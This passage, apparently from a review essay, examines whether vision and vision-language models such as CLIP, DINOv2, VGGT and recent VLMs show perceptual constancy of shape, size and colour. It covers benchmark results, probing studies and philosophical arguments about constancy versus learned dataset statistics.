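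The researchers labelled the background of each photograph by hand. For each animal, they found the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, and kept the animal if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows results for several models on the resulting easy and hard groups.

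| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million LAION images (used to choose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 400 million LAION images | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 2 billion LAION images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 1 billion filtered web images | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 points |
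| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |

Training CLIP ViT-B/16 on five times as many LAION images barely changed its drop in accuracy, as we would expect if the extra images repeat the same associations between animals and places. Larger CLIP models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller drops.

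Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds, although CLIP is more robust on the usual tests. But the comparison is biased against CLIP, because CLIP's errors determined which groups went into the test. The CLIP model used for the selection has by far the largest drop in the table. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. The advantage of ImageNet models also depends on which models we compare. ResNet-50 and the CLIP model trained on filtered images have similar accuracy on the easy group, and their drops differ by less than a point.

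*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP distinguishes real members of a class from misleading images better than linear classifiers do. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of misleading images, which here include 50 artefacts already known from an existing dataset and cases discovered through CLIP's own components. CLIP may well have avoided some of ImageNet's misleading associations while acquiring others from the web.

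Differences in background may not account for the whole drop either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that cutting the animals out of the photographs and placing them on plain grey reduced the gap between the two groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points for a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 image network. More than half the gap remained, so the hard photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the animals' poses or how clearly they are visible.

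*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring which parts of a picture CLIP uses. The method groups similar patches, blocks attention to one group at a time and records how much the match between picture and label falls. By this measure, the background was mainly responsible for only 6.2% of CLIP's errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was much more common. But the background can change which of two similar animals CLIP chooses even when CLIP relies mainly on the animal itself, so these percentages may understate the background's influence.

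Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment gives stronger evidence that backgrounds matter. They used an image-editing model to place each of 33 kinds of object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have introduced flaws that contributed to the drop, but the large differences between classes suggest that CLIP depends on the setting far more for some objects than for others.

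The earlier mathematical model of cows on grass and camels on sand, in which detailed captions made the animal outweigh the ground, helps to explain when this happens. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same model but let the ground be a stronger signal than the animal. With $\mu$ for the strength of the ground, and with $p$ (how often animal and ground go together in training) and $\sigma^2$ (how much the animals vary) as before, a typical cow on sand gets a score for "cow" of

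$$\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, this is 1 when $\mu$ is 1, so the model labels the cow correctly. It falls to 0 when $\mu$ is 1.5 and to −1 when $\mu$ is 2, where the model labels the cow a camel. Detailed captions therefore help only if the background is not too prominent.

The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each kind of object usually had a particular background colour. When the colours changed, CLIP's contrastive loss gave no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even with captions that named the colour. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which also reports experiments with synthetic pre-training data, uses CounterAnimal for a stricter test of the same kind. It trains a classifier to tell apart two similar animals that always appear on different backgrounds, then tests it on photographs that include some with the backgrounds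 swapped.

### How much of the gain remains without coverage

Most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models on drawings and paintings depends on having seen such images in training. When trained without them, CLIP kept 45% of its accuracy on the cleaned test sets, but its effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts) fell close to that of ImageNet-trained models. Its remaining accuracy was still far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on these tests. CLIP could be using the contours and arrangements of parts that drawings share with photographs, but the experiments do not identify which features it uses.

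Models can transfer much more once their training data include some drawings. The 70% that Kempf and colleagues recovered without sketches of the tested classes suggests that the training data need not include every class in every style. Their comparison with ordinary classifiers suggests that captions may also help.

On the photographic test sets ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, the photograph-only models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full range of LAION images. Removing the closest matches to ObjectNet from the training data had also made almost no difference. Drawings and near-copies in the training data therefore cannot explain why CLIP is more robust to the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds in ObjectNet.

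Coverage might still explain it, because photographs on the web probably show chairs from more angles and in more places than ImageNet does. Neither study removed photographs by viewpoint, so we don't know from them whether CLIP needs to have seen a chair from above to recognise one from that angle. Removing photographs by viewpoint would be harder than removing drawings. A classifier can identify most drawings by their flat texture, but whether a viewpoint is unusual depends on the object. For example, people often photograph plates from directly above, but rarely chairs.

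## Tests of viewpoint, size and colour constancy in large models

A model can correctly name a chair seen from above without representing anything about the chair's shape, so correct naming alone is not enough to show constancy.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test includes trials in which the image varies while the distal property, such as an object's physical size, stays fixed. It also includes control trials in which the property changes while the image stays much the same.

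| Property | Property fixed, image varies | Control: property changes, image stays similar |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A round plate seen from above and from the side | A slanted round plate and an oval plate facing the viewer |
| Size | The same car 10 metres and 40 metres away | A four-metre car 40 metres away and a one-metre model of it 10 metres away |
| Colour | White paper in sunlight and in shade | White paper in shade and grey paper in sunlight |

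The size control works because an object's height in the image, $h$, depends on both its real height $H$ and its distance $D$:

$$h = \frac{fH}{D}$$

where $f$ is a constant of the camera. The real car is four times as large as the model but also four times as far away, so the two fill the same part of the picture. The colour control has a similar basis. The light a matt surface sends to the camera is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. White paper that reflects 90% of 100 units sends back 90 units, and so does grey paper that reflects 30% of 300 units.

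Without the controls, a program could get a perfect score by always answering "the same", or it could rely on general knowledge, such as that plates are usually round. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) includes this kind of control for whole scenes. A VLM sees two pictures and must answer yes if they could show the same scene, and no if an object is missing, added or changed. Most tests of viewpoint are simpler and only require the model to name an object.

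### Objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that very large networks trained on very large datasets were quite robust to unusual poses. These included Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that, in that earlier work, networks trained on rotated pictures performed well when an object was rotated within the picture plane but still had trouble when it was rotated in depth. A program can easily rotate a photograph during training, but it cannot turn a chair in the photograph to show its underside. The networks' robustness evidently did not extend far beyond the kind of rotation they were trained on.

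Ollikka and colleagues compared how well networks and people recognise objects. They rendered three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, such as a violin, a canoe and a stretcher, upright and in unusual poses, without a background. For each picture, people and networks chose between the correct name and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed in both cases by visual noise. All 24 later saw the pictures again without a time limit.

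| Observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People recognised objects in unusual poses as accurately as in ordinary ones when they had enough time, and they took about two seconds on average. With only 40 milliseconds, they did about as well as the image networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need additional processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose, perhaps involving feedback between areas of the brain. The networks pass every image through the same fixed sequence of layers, so a hard image gets no more processing than an easy one.

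In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for 200 milliseconds. The effect of viewing time strengthens the suspicion that such brief displays limited people's performance.

People and networks were equally accurate at 40 milliseconds but differed in their mistakes. All five networks labelled one picture of a stretcher as a matchstick, while most people got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the networks responded to the stretcher's thin legs and people to its overall structure. People had more trouble than the networks with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade but whose markings the networks could use. These examples are hand-picked, but the networks' errors were also statistically more consistent with one another than with people's.

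The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. The researchers used Noisy Student to select the poses, and it had failed on almost half of those in the final set. It failed on only 14.5% of random poses, which helps to explain why Abbas and Deny found large networks fairly robust. The other five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that Noisy Student had recognised and 54.2% on those it had missed. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on both, so the selection explains only part of the gap between people and networks.

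The artificial look of the pictures cannot explain it either, because the five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were within ten degrees of their usual pose.

Gemini's result has several possible explanations. Google may have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects, and its training data may have included the computer models of the objects, which were available online. A VLM also receives the two possible answers along with the picture and can use them to reinterpret it, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. Whatever the explanation, a correct answer does not necessarily mean that the model represented the stretcher's shape or orientation.

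### Matching an object across views

A better test of shape constancy does not require naming objects. In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) used sets of three pictures, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing a different object. To pick out the different object, an observer must match an object across two unlike images and reject a similar-looking alternative.

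The benchmark, MOCHI, has more than 2,000 of these sets. Some contain two everyday objects of the same class, such as two lamps, without surface textures. Others contain computer-generated abstract shapes that have no names. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

To test the networks, the researchers gave each picture to a network separately and took the resulting vector. They then trained a simple classifier on other sets of pictures to decide, from the difference between two vectors, whether the pictures showed the same object. The score rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

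$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

People scored 78%. The largest DINOv2 model scored 44%, which corresponds to picking the right picture from three about 63% of the time. The best CLIP model scored 33%. MAE, which is trained to fill in missing patches of images, was no better than chance at any size. Scale helped only moderately. The smallest DINOv2 model scored 33%, and the largest has about thirteen times as many parameters.

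The average hides large differences between conditions. DINOv2 performed almost as well as people when the objects differed in simple features such as colour and texture, but it often fell to chance when the objects were similar and differed in how their parts fitted together. The trials with similar objects most resemble the control in a constancy test. If a model does well only when the objects look different in other ways, its results do not show that it can recognise a shape across viewpoints.

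People had up to ten seconds to respond, and took longest on the trials where DINOv2 did worst. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw such pictures for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as the networks. The researchers think people use the extra time to move their eyes over an object and combine what they see.

#### Networks trained on several views

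Two years later, a different kind of network reached the human level. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that processes several pictures of a scene at once. It was trained to predict the camera's position for each picture and the distance to the surface at every pixel. It had no built-in rules of geometry and was not trained on the matching task.

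VGGT also estimates how reliable each distance is. Apart from a term for how distance changes between neighbouring pixels, its loss for distance is

$$L = \sum_i \left(c_i\,\lvert \hat d_i - d_i \rvert - \alpha \log c_i\right)$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the predicted distance at pixel $i$, $d_i$ is the true distance, $c_i$ is the network's confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. For a pixel with error $e$, the loss is lowest when $c = \alpha/e$, so confidence should double when the error halves. The network can learn which kinds of image usually lead to large errors, although the error itself is not available in advance.

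Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to find the odd picture. They gave VGGT the three possible pairs in turn, averaged the confidence over the two pairs containing each picture, and chose the picture with the lowest average. For example, two views of the same lamp might give a confidence of 8, and pairing each of them with a different lamp might give 3 and 4 (the values are invented). The different lamp then averages 3.5, and the other two pictures average 5.5 and 6, so the answer is the different lamp.

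VGGT averaged 83.0% across the conditions and people averaged 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-L, whose features VGGT uses as input, scored 28.5%. VGGT performed at human level on abstract shapes as well as everyday objects, so recognising familiar kinds of object cannot explain its success.

Trials that were hard for VGGT also tended to be hard for people. People were right on 63.0% of the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of those where it was most confident. They took up to a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because some trials are harder for any observer, rather than because people and VGGT solve them in the same way.

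VGGT may have outperformed DINOv2 partly because it compares two pictures directly, while DINOv2 processes each one alone. The readout may also have contributed to the gap. The 2026 study used the raw similarity of DINOv2's vectors, but the same model had scored higher, at 40%, with the trained classifier in 2024. That is still far below VGGT's score, so the readout alone cannot explain the gap.

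The researchers conclude that learning from multiple views is enough for human-level perception of three-dimensional shape. This claim is too strong, because they also tested three other multi-view networks and none reached the human level.

High confidence also does not guarantee that a network has found a real match or has the shape right. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that networks of this kind can return confident-looking geometry for pictures that provide little or no valid evidence about a shared scene. This failing would make mismatched pairs look like good matches, which would tend to lower VGGT's score on the matching task, so VGGT's success is unlikely to depend on it.

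General-purpose VLMs have done less well on a related task. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, models had to compare two views of a scene and find the object whose change of position did not fit the three-dimensional layout. Leading models did significantly worse than people.

### Reading depth and slant from a network

Matching tests show what a network can do, but not whether it represents a property such as the slant of a plate. Researchers test for this with probes, which are small networks trained to predict a property from the internal values of a larger network. The larger network stays unchanged while the probe is trained.

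El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, trained probes to estimate the distance of each visible point and the direction the surface faces there. This direction, the surface normal, is needed to distinguish a slanted round plate from an oval one facing the viewer.

DINOv2 did best on both. Its probes recovered details as fine as a cow's ear and the legs of a chair, and its estimates of surface direction were competitive with those of specialised models. CLIP did poorly, and its probes produced blurred depth maps that seemed to follow rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Such a rule works for many photographs of rooms, because floors usually appear at the bottom and face upwards, but it is much less useful for single objects, which can face in any direction. CLIP's estimates for single objects were clearly wrong.

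This result illustrates how a model can learn regularities of photographs without representing the particular surface in view. It also fits CLIP's training on captions, which seldom mention slant. But the models differed in their training images as well as their training methods, so the comparison cannot show that captions caused the weakness.

A constant representation of an object should also allow a network to find the same point on it in another view. El Banani and colleagues tested this by matching the patches in different views whose vectors were most similar. Most models succeeded when the viewpoint changed little but did badly when it changed a lot. DINOv2 did better than most, but its matches for indoor scenes were also poor after large changes.

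The errors of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, suggest why. When El Banani and colleagues used it to match pictures of chairs from very different viewpoints, it often confused one leg with another. It seemed to represent something like "the chair leg on the right of the picture" instead of a particular leg, and a different leg is on the right when the chair is turned around. They conclude that the models' representations are consistent across similar views but not truly three-dimensional.

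Other probes give a somewhat different ranking. *ImageNet3D* (2024) used a linear probe to estimate the orientation of whole objects. DINOv2 again came first, but MAE, which had done badly at depth, came second. The differences between models were also much smaller. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) warns that depth and consistency across views are not always the best measures of what a model represents about three-dimensional structure. A poor result with one probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

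#### Depth in ViT-22B

ViT-22B, the large transformer with a shape bias of 87%, learned from class labels that contain no information about distance. Dehghani and colleagues still estimated distances from its last layer, using street scenes from a driving dataset that includes laser measurements of the true distances. They compared a linear readout with a larger decoder and repeated the comparison on two smaller transformers.

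| Network | Estimates within 10% of the true distance, linear readout | The same, larger decoder |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.4% | 59.4% |
| ViT-e | 33.2% | 63.1% |
| ViT-22B | 41.2% | 70.2% |

ViT-e and ViT-22B were trained on the same images, so ViT-22B's better results suggest that a larger network preserves more information about distance. The gap between the two readouts shows how much the results depend on the readout method. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that ViT-22B retains much geometric information, but that a simple readout can use only part of it. Some of the inference about distance may also happen in the larger decoder.

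Distance is easier to estimate in street scenes because a car's camera stays at about the same height above the road, which makes a patch's position in the picture a good clue to its distance. Bonnen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a program can estimate depth from two-dimensional cues such as texture gradients, shading and blur. People use such cues too, so relying on them does not rule out constancy. But constancy also requires combining the estimated slant or distance with the object's outline to work out its real shape or size, and a depth probe does not test that step.

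The evidence for shape constancy across viewpoints is fairly strong for VGGT. It matched unfamiliar shapes and rejected similar ones, although comparing two pictures is not the same as seeing from one picture that a plate is round. The evidence is mixed for DINOv2, which represents slant well but often fails to match similar objects. It is weak for CLIP, even though CLIP is more robust to ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints than ordinary ImageNet models are.

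### Shape, size and colour in 155 vision-language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all three properties directly in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, ConstancyBench, consists of questions about photographs and videos, most of them newly collected and some from classic psychology experiments. The paper reports 236 experiments, but the numbers in its description of the dataset add up to 253.

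The 155 VLMs averaged 72% accuracy for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size, after the researchers removed outliers. Accuracy ranged from under 20% for some small open models to over 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main results include neither human scores nor the accuracy expected from guessing, so an average of 58% is hard to interpret. If most questions had two possible answers, 58% would be only slightly better than chance.

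Larger models did better. With the number of parameters $P$ in billions, the fitted line for overall accuracy is approximately

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.48 + 0.12\,\log_{10} P$$

A model with 10 billion parameters should therefore score about 60%, and one with 100 billion about 72%. Parameter count accounted for 28% of the variation between models overall, but only 10% on the colour tests.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that size constancy improves sharply beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters, much as some other abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models, but the straight line they fitted does not show such a jump. The improvement with model size might also reflect better language skills or general knowledge, since larger VLMs usually have both.

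General knowledge is a problem for the benchmark as a whole. To explain what it tests, Sun and colleagues describe a white wall under different lights, a distant car that looks as large as a near one, and a round plate seen at an angle. A model could answer questions about all of these without constancy:

| Scene | Answer available from general knowledge | Control in which that answer would be wrong |
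|---|---|---|
| White wall in yellowish light | Walls are often white, and lamps make them look yellow | A pale yellow wall in white light |
| Near car and distant car | Cars are about the same size, and distant things look smaller | A full-size car and a toy car |
| Round plate seen at an angle | Plates are round | An oval plate facing the viewer |

The models' training data may also include descriptions of the psychology experiments. A model that recognises a textbook demonstration can repeat the textbook's explanation without measuring anything in the picture. The paper's description of its experiments doesn't mention matched controls like those in the last column, so a score above 90% cannot rule out these alternative explanations.

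Sun and colleagues leave open whether the scores reflect functional constancy, which is genuine invariance to physical changes such as new lighting or distance, or correlational constancy, which results from training on enough similar images. They say the distinction will be important for judging whether VLMs have perceptual understanding. They also suspect that shape was the easiest property because models could use simple geometric shortcuts. If so, the shape average, the highest of the three, may be the least informative.

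Even functional constancy, defined this way, asks for less than human constancy does, since a model could be invariant to lighting by ignoring it.

### Consistency in the models of late 2026

The VLMs in ConstancyBench and the unusual-pose study are now old, and newer ones are much better at simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions, some in text only and some with pictures. For example, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and name the colour of certain letters in a neon sign.

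The questions come in groups of four close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

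Some of this drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The lower figure therefore does not show that small changes in a picture are especially confusing. The researchers also kept only initial questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the test contains more hard cases than a random set of easy questions would.

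Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. This suggests that many of the remaining errors arise when a model extracts information from the image, not when it reasons about that information, since more reasoning cannot recover a detail that the image network has lost.

Humanity's First Exam measures a kind of consistency that constancy would require, but it does not test constancy itself. A variant that shows different mugs is a new question with its own answer. A constancy test would show the same mugs from another angle or in another light and check whether the model's answer about their shape or colour stayed the same.

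### Distance errors and size constancy

Size constancy requires a model to take distance into account. By the formula for image size, a model that overestimates an object's distance by 20% will also overestimate its size by 20%, unless other clues correct the mistake. Recent tests suggest that models are still weak at judging distance.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive puzzles in which they click and drag things in three-dimensional scenes on a screen. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 278 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon on 222. Misjudged depth caused 34% to 46% of each model's failures, more than any other cause. Every click and drag landed where the model had aimed it, so mouse control did not cause the failures. Seeing the result of an action did not reliably help, because the models often misread that image too.

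*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve intuitively. Errors of perception accounted for 53% of them. The causes included misjudging whether something would fit and mistaking an overlap in the picture for a relation in space. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests that different models share a weakness.

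A third test shows why scores need a baseline. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people averaged 70.0% over 13 tasks and the best model averaged 51.5%. Always giving the single best fixed answer for each task, without looking at the picture, would have scored 36.7%. The models often judged individual properties correctly but still got the final answer wrong, so a model that can report a property does not necessarily use it consistently.

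The evidence for size constancy is weak. The lowest average on ConstancyBench was for size, models can answer from memory when objects are familiar, and even the strongest recent models often misjudge the distances they would need to actually estimate size. ViT-22B shows that an image network can retain information about distance, but not that it uses this information to work out size. However, none of these studies held an object's size fixed while varying its distance, and a model that misjudges depth in a puzzle may still correctly identify a distant car as full-size.

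### Colour constancy and indifference to colour

Some colour tests measure almost the opposite of constancy. *ColorBench* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs, includes pictures in which a program has recoloured an object or the whole image. The model is asked the same question before and after the change, such as how many objects there are. The answer does not depend on colour, so a robust model gives the same one both times.

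If a program turns one of three cars from red to blue and a model still counts three, the model shows a useful kind of invariance, but it could do this by ignoring colour completely. Colour constancy requires the model to keep reporting a red car as red when the light changes, and to report the change if the paint itself becomes blue. A model that discards colour cannot do this.

Recolouring a whole image is closer to a change of light, because it can alter every surface at once. But it resembles real lighting only if the colours change as they would under a different lamp. To test colour constancy, the question would still have to be about the colour of a surface.

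Newer tests include colour, but mostly test whether models can identify it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra trailed another recent model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at colour perception, although newer models had generally improved. The neon-sign question in Humanity's First Exam requires a model to find particular letters and name their colours. A correct answer in either case does not show that the model can separate a surface's colour from the colour of the light falling on it.

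ConstancyBench provides most of the evidence about colour constancy in VLMs, but this evidence is weak because the best models' high scores could reflect constancy or knowledge of what colour walls usually are. Arend and Reeves's experiment with people suggests a better test. A model would see the same paint under two lights and answer whether the light reaching the camera is the same and whether the paint is the same. In the control, it would see two different paints under lights chosen to produce the same pixel values. A model with colour constancy would have to reverse both answers, saying that the light reaching the camera is the same but the paint is different.

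## Constancy or dataset statistics: the arguments on each side

Suppose a model gives the label "chair" to three pictures: a photograph of an ordinary wooden chair, a pencil sketch of a chair, and a photograph of a chair lying on its back with its legs in the air. One explanation is that the model represents the chair's shape and continues to do so while the image changes. Another is that its training images included photographs, sketches and overturned furniture, and that it learned to connect each of them with the same word. A sceptic about constancy in these models can argue for the second explanation from three premises:

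1. Constancy is systematic. A system that has it represents a property as the same across changes in the image, including changes it has not met before.
2. The models' gains in shape bias and robustness follow what their training images covered.
3. A model that had only absorbed the statistics of its training images would show this pattern, so statistics explain the gains better than constancy does.

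If all three are true, a model's gains on these tests are not evidence of constancy, though the model might still have it.

The opposing argument starts from other findings:

1. Large models use shape somewhat as people do. ViT-22B has a shape bias of 87%, and SigLIP can usually tell apart two animals made from the same 16 pieces.
2. They can apply what they have learned to kinds of image that their training did not cover.
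3. Probes can recover distance and the direction of surfaces from networks that nobody trained to report them.
4. Representing the real shapes of objects would explain all three findings better than a separate explanation for each.

On this view, some of the models probably have constancy, at least to a degree.

The evidence for constancy comes from different models, so it only weakly supports the claim that any one of them has constancy. CLIP recognises objects in many styles but did poorly when probed for slant, whereas DINOv2 did well on slant but often failed to match similar objects across views.

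Probes also show only that information is present in the network. A photograph's pixels contain information about slant, since people and programs can estimate slant from them, but the pixels do not represent slant. The probe results would support constancy much better if the network used this information. Researchers could test this by altering the internal values that a probe uses to estimate slant and checking whether the model's answer about a plate's roundness changes accordingly.

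### Success outside past experience

Burge's definition requires a system to represent a property as the same despite large variation in what reaches the sensor, but the variation need not be new to the system. The sceptic has a good reason to require novelty, because otherwise a program that had stored a picture of one plate from every angle might qualify. But a strict novelty requirement would also disqualify people.

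Burge's formation principles, as Adams and Maher explain them, depend on the environment staying roughly as it was. Many of the models of colour constancy that Cohen reviews also rely on assumptions about the scene. One assumes that the median lightness in a scene belongs to a mid-grey surface, and another that the lightest surface is white. A visual system that relied on the second would go wrong in a coal cellar where the lightest thing was a grey bucket. Cohen also cites evidence that people have better colour constancy for familiar kinds of object, such as common fruits and vegetables.

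People also fall short of full constancy when they can see an object clearly. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, describes experiments going back to the 1930s in which the shape people reported lay between the projected shape and the real one, but closer to the real one. People asked how an object looks tend to correct too little for the viewing angle or distance, while people asked what the object is really like correct fully or too much. When Franz Hillebrand asked people in 1902 to arrange black cords on a white table top so that the cords looked parallel, they set them to spread apart with distance.

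A ratio can express how far an observer corrects for the viewing angle:

$$k = \frac{p-r}{d-r}$$

Here $d$ is the ratio of the object's real height to its width, $r$ is the same ratio in the image, and $p$ is the ratio the observer reports. For a round plate slanted by 60 degrees, $d$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.5. An observer who reports 0.8 has a $k$ of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Reporting the image's ratio gives a $k$ of 0, and overcorrecting gives a $k$ above 1. If human constancy comes in degrees, occasional or partial failure does not show that a network lacks it.

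The sceptic is right, however, that constancy extends to unfamiliar things. Cohen cites a 1911 study by Katz, who found colour constancy for objects that people had presumably never seen before and whose colours they could not have remembered. Newborn babies appear to have size constancy at short distances despite having hardly any visual experience, so this ability presumably evolved. A network starts from random weights, so it must learn in training what humans gain from both evolution and childhood. Comparing its training images only with what one person has seen would therefore understate how much past experience contributes to human constancy.

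A fairer requirement would be that a model with constancy should cope with new objects, and with familiar objects at new angles, but may fail where the regularities it learned no longer hold. People can see the shape of a vase they have never seen before, but they misjudge the Ames room, which breaks the usual relation between rooms and their images. VGGT comes close to meeting this requirement, since it matched abstract shapes across views as well as people did. DINOv2 met it mainly when the objects also differed in simple features such as colour and texture.

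### Drawings and viewpoints

The best evidence for the sceptic's second premise is that CLIP recognised far fewer drawings after experimenters removed drawings from its training images. But a sketch of a chair is a separate object made of paper and graphite, not the same chair under different viewing conditions. A sketch and a photograph need not even depict chairs of the same shape, since one might show a rocking chair and the other an office chair.

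Recognising both as chairs therefore depends mainly on categorisation. An animal could have excellent shape constancy for real chairs and still not recognise a line drawing of one. The removal experiments show how far CLIP can extend a category to a new style, but they don't test whether it represents a shape as the same when the viewpoint changes.

The evidence that gains follow the training data's coverage is weaker for viewpoint. It comes mainly from networks trained on rotated pictures, which coped with rotation in the picture plane but still had trouble with rotation in depth. This result fits the sceptic's account, but it comes from studies of networks that had already been trained. The sceptic's second premise is therefore best supported for changes of style, which matter least for constancy.

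The same distinction weakens the opposing argument. When CLIP's training included sketches of other objects, it recovered most of the possible gain on sketches. This is evidence that CLIP can combine a familiar category with a familiar style, but it does not show that CLIP separates an object's shape from its slant.

### Statistics of scenes and statistics of labels

The sceptic's third premise treats constancy and learned statistics as competing explanations. In one family of models that Cohen describes, however, constancy works by using statistics. These Bayesian models combine what reaches the eye with prior probabilities, meaning how likely each arrangement of the world was to begin with. For a plate with shape $s$ and slant $\theta$ that produces an image $I$, the rule is

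$$P(s,\theta \mid I) \;\propto\; P(I \mid s,\theta)\,P(s,\theta)$$

The last term is the prior probability of that shape at that slant, and the term before it is the probability that such a plate would produce this image.

An ellipse half as high as it is wide could come from a round plate slanted by 60 degrees or an oval plate facing the viewer. Suppose that, in the system's experience, the first is nine times as common as the second. Going by the outline alone, the probability that the plate is round is 90%. Now suppose the pattern on the plate looks equally coarse at both rims, which is 20 times more likely if the plate faces the viewer. The odds change from 9 to 1 in favour of the round plate to 9 to 20 against it, and the probability that the plate is round drops to 31%. (All these values are invented.)

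A system could learn every number in this calculation from experience and still be able to distinguish a round plate from an oval one with the same outline in the image. A classifier may instead learn a much simpler statistic, how often an ellipse of this kind goes with the word "plate", which gives the same answer for both plates. The sceptic therefore needs to show not just that a model learned from its dataset, but that it learned only which images go with which words, rather than how shape and slant jointly produce images.

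### What varied training could make a state represent

In *The nature of perceptual constancies*, Schulte (2021) argues that the standard definitions do not give a clear and substantive account of constancy, and that philosophers cannot settle the dispute about Burge's criterion without one. Schulte develops a general account from typical examples. Schulte's 2018 theory bears more directly on training data, because it uses constancy to explain why a perceptual state represents an object rather than its image. Balthazar explains and criticises this theory in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*.

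The theory is a form of teleosemantics, which holds that what a state represents depends on what the system has the function of responding to. Certain toads have nerve cells that fire when a small, elongated object moves past lengthwise, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. The object makes the cells fire only by producing a pattern of light on the retina. Evolution seems to have selected the cells for responding to both, which leaves open whether they represent the object or the pattern.

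Schulte's answer depends on size constancy. An object one centimetre high produces a retinal image of 2 degrees when it is fairly far away and 32 degrees when it is very close, and the cells normally fire in both cases. The object was present on all the past occasions that led evolution to favour these cells, but no single retinal pattern was, so the cells represent the object.

Balthazar points out that this only works if the retinal patterns varied in the past. If the toad's ancestors had met prey at only one distance, the prey and one retinal pattern would always have occurred together. That history would not favour either the prey or the pattern as what the cells represent, even if the cells could have coped with other distances.

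The same reasoning could apply to networks if training can give their internal states functions, as natural selection does for animals. If a network is trained only on images of plates from directly above, the circle and the plate always occur together, so nothing in its training makes its "plate" state represent the plate rather than the circle. If the images show plates from all angles, the outlines vary, but the plate is common to them all. On this view, broad training data help the state represent something in the world, and we would expect a model's abilities to match what its training covered.

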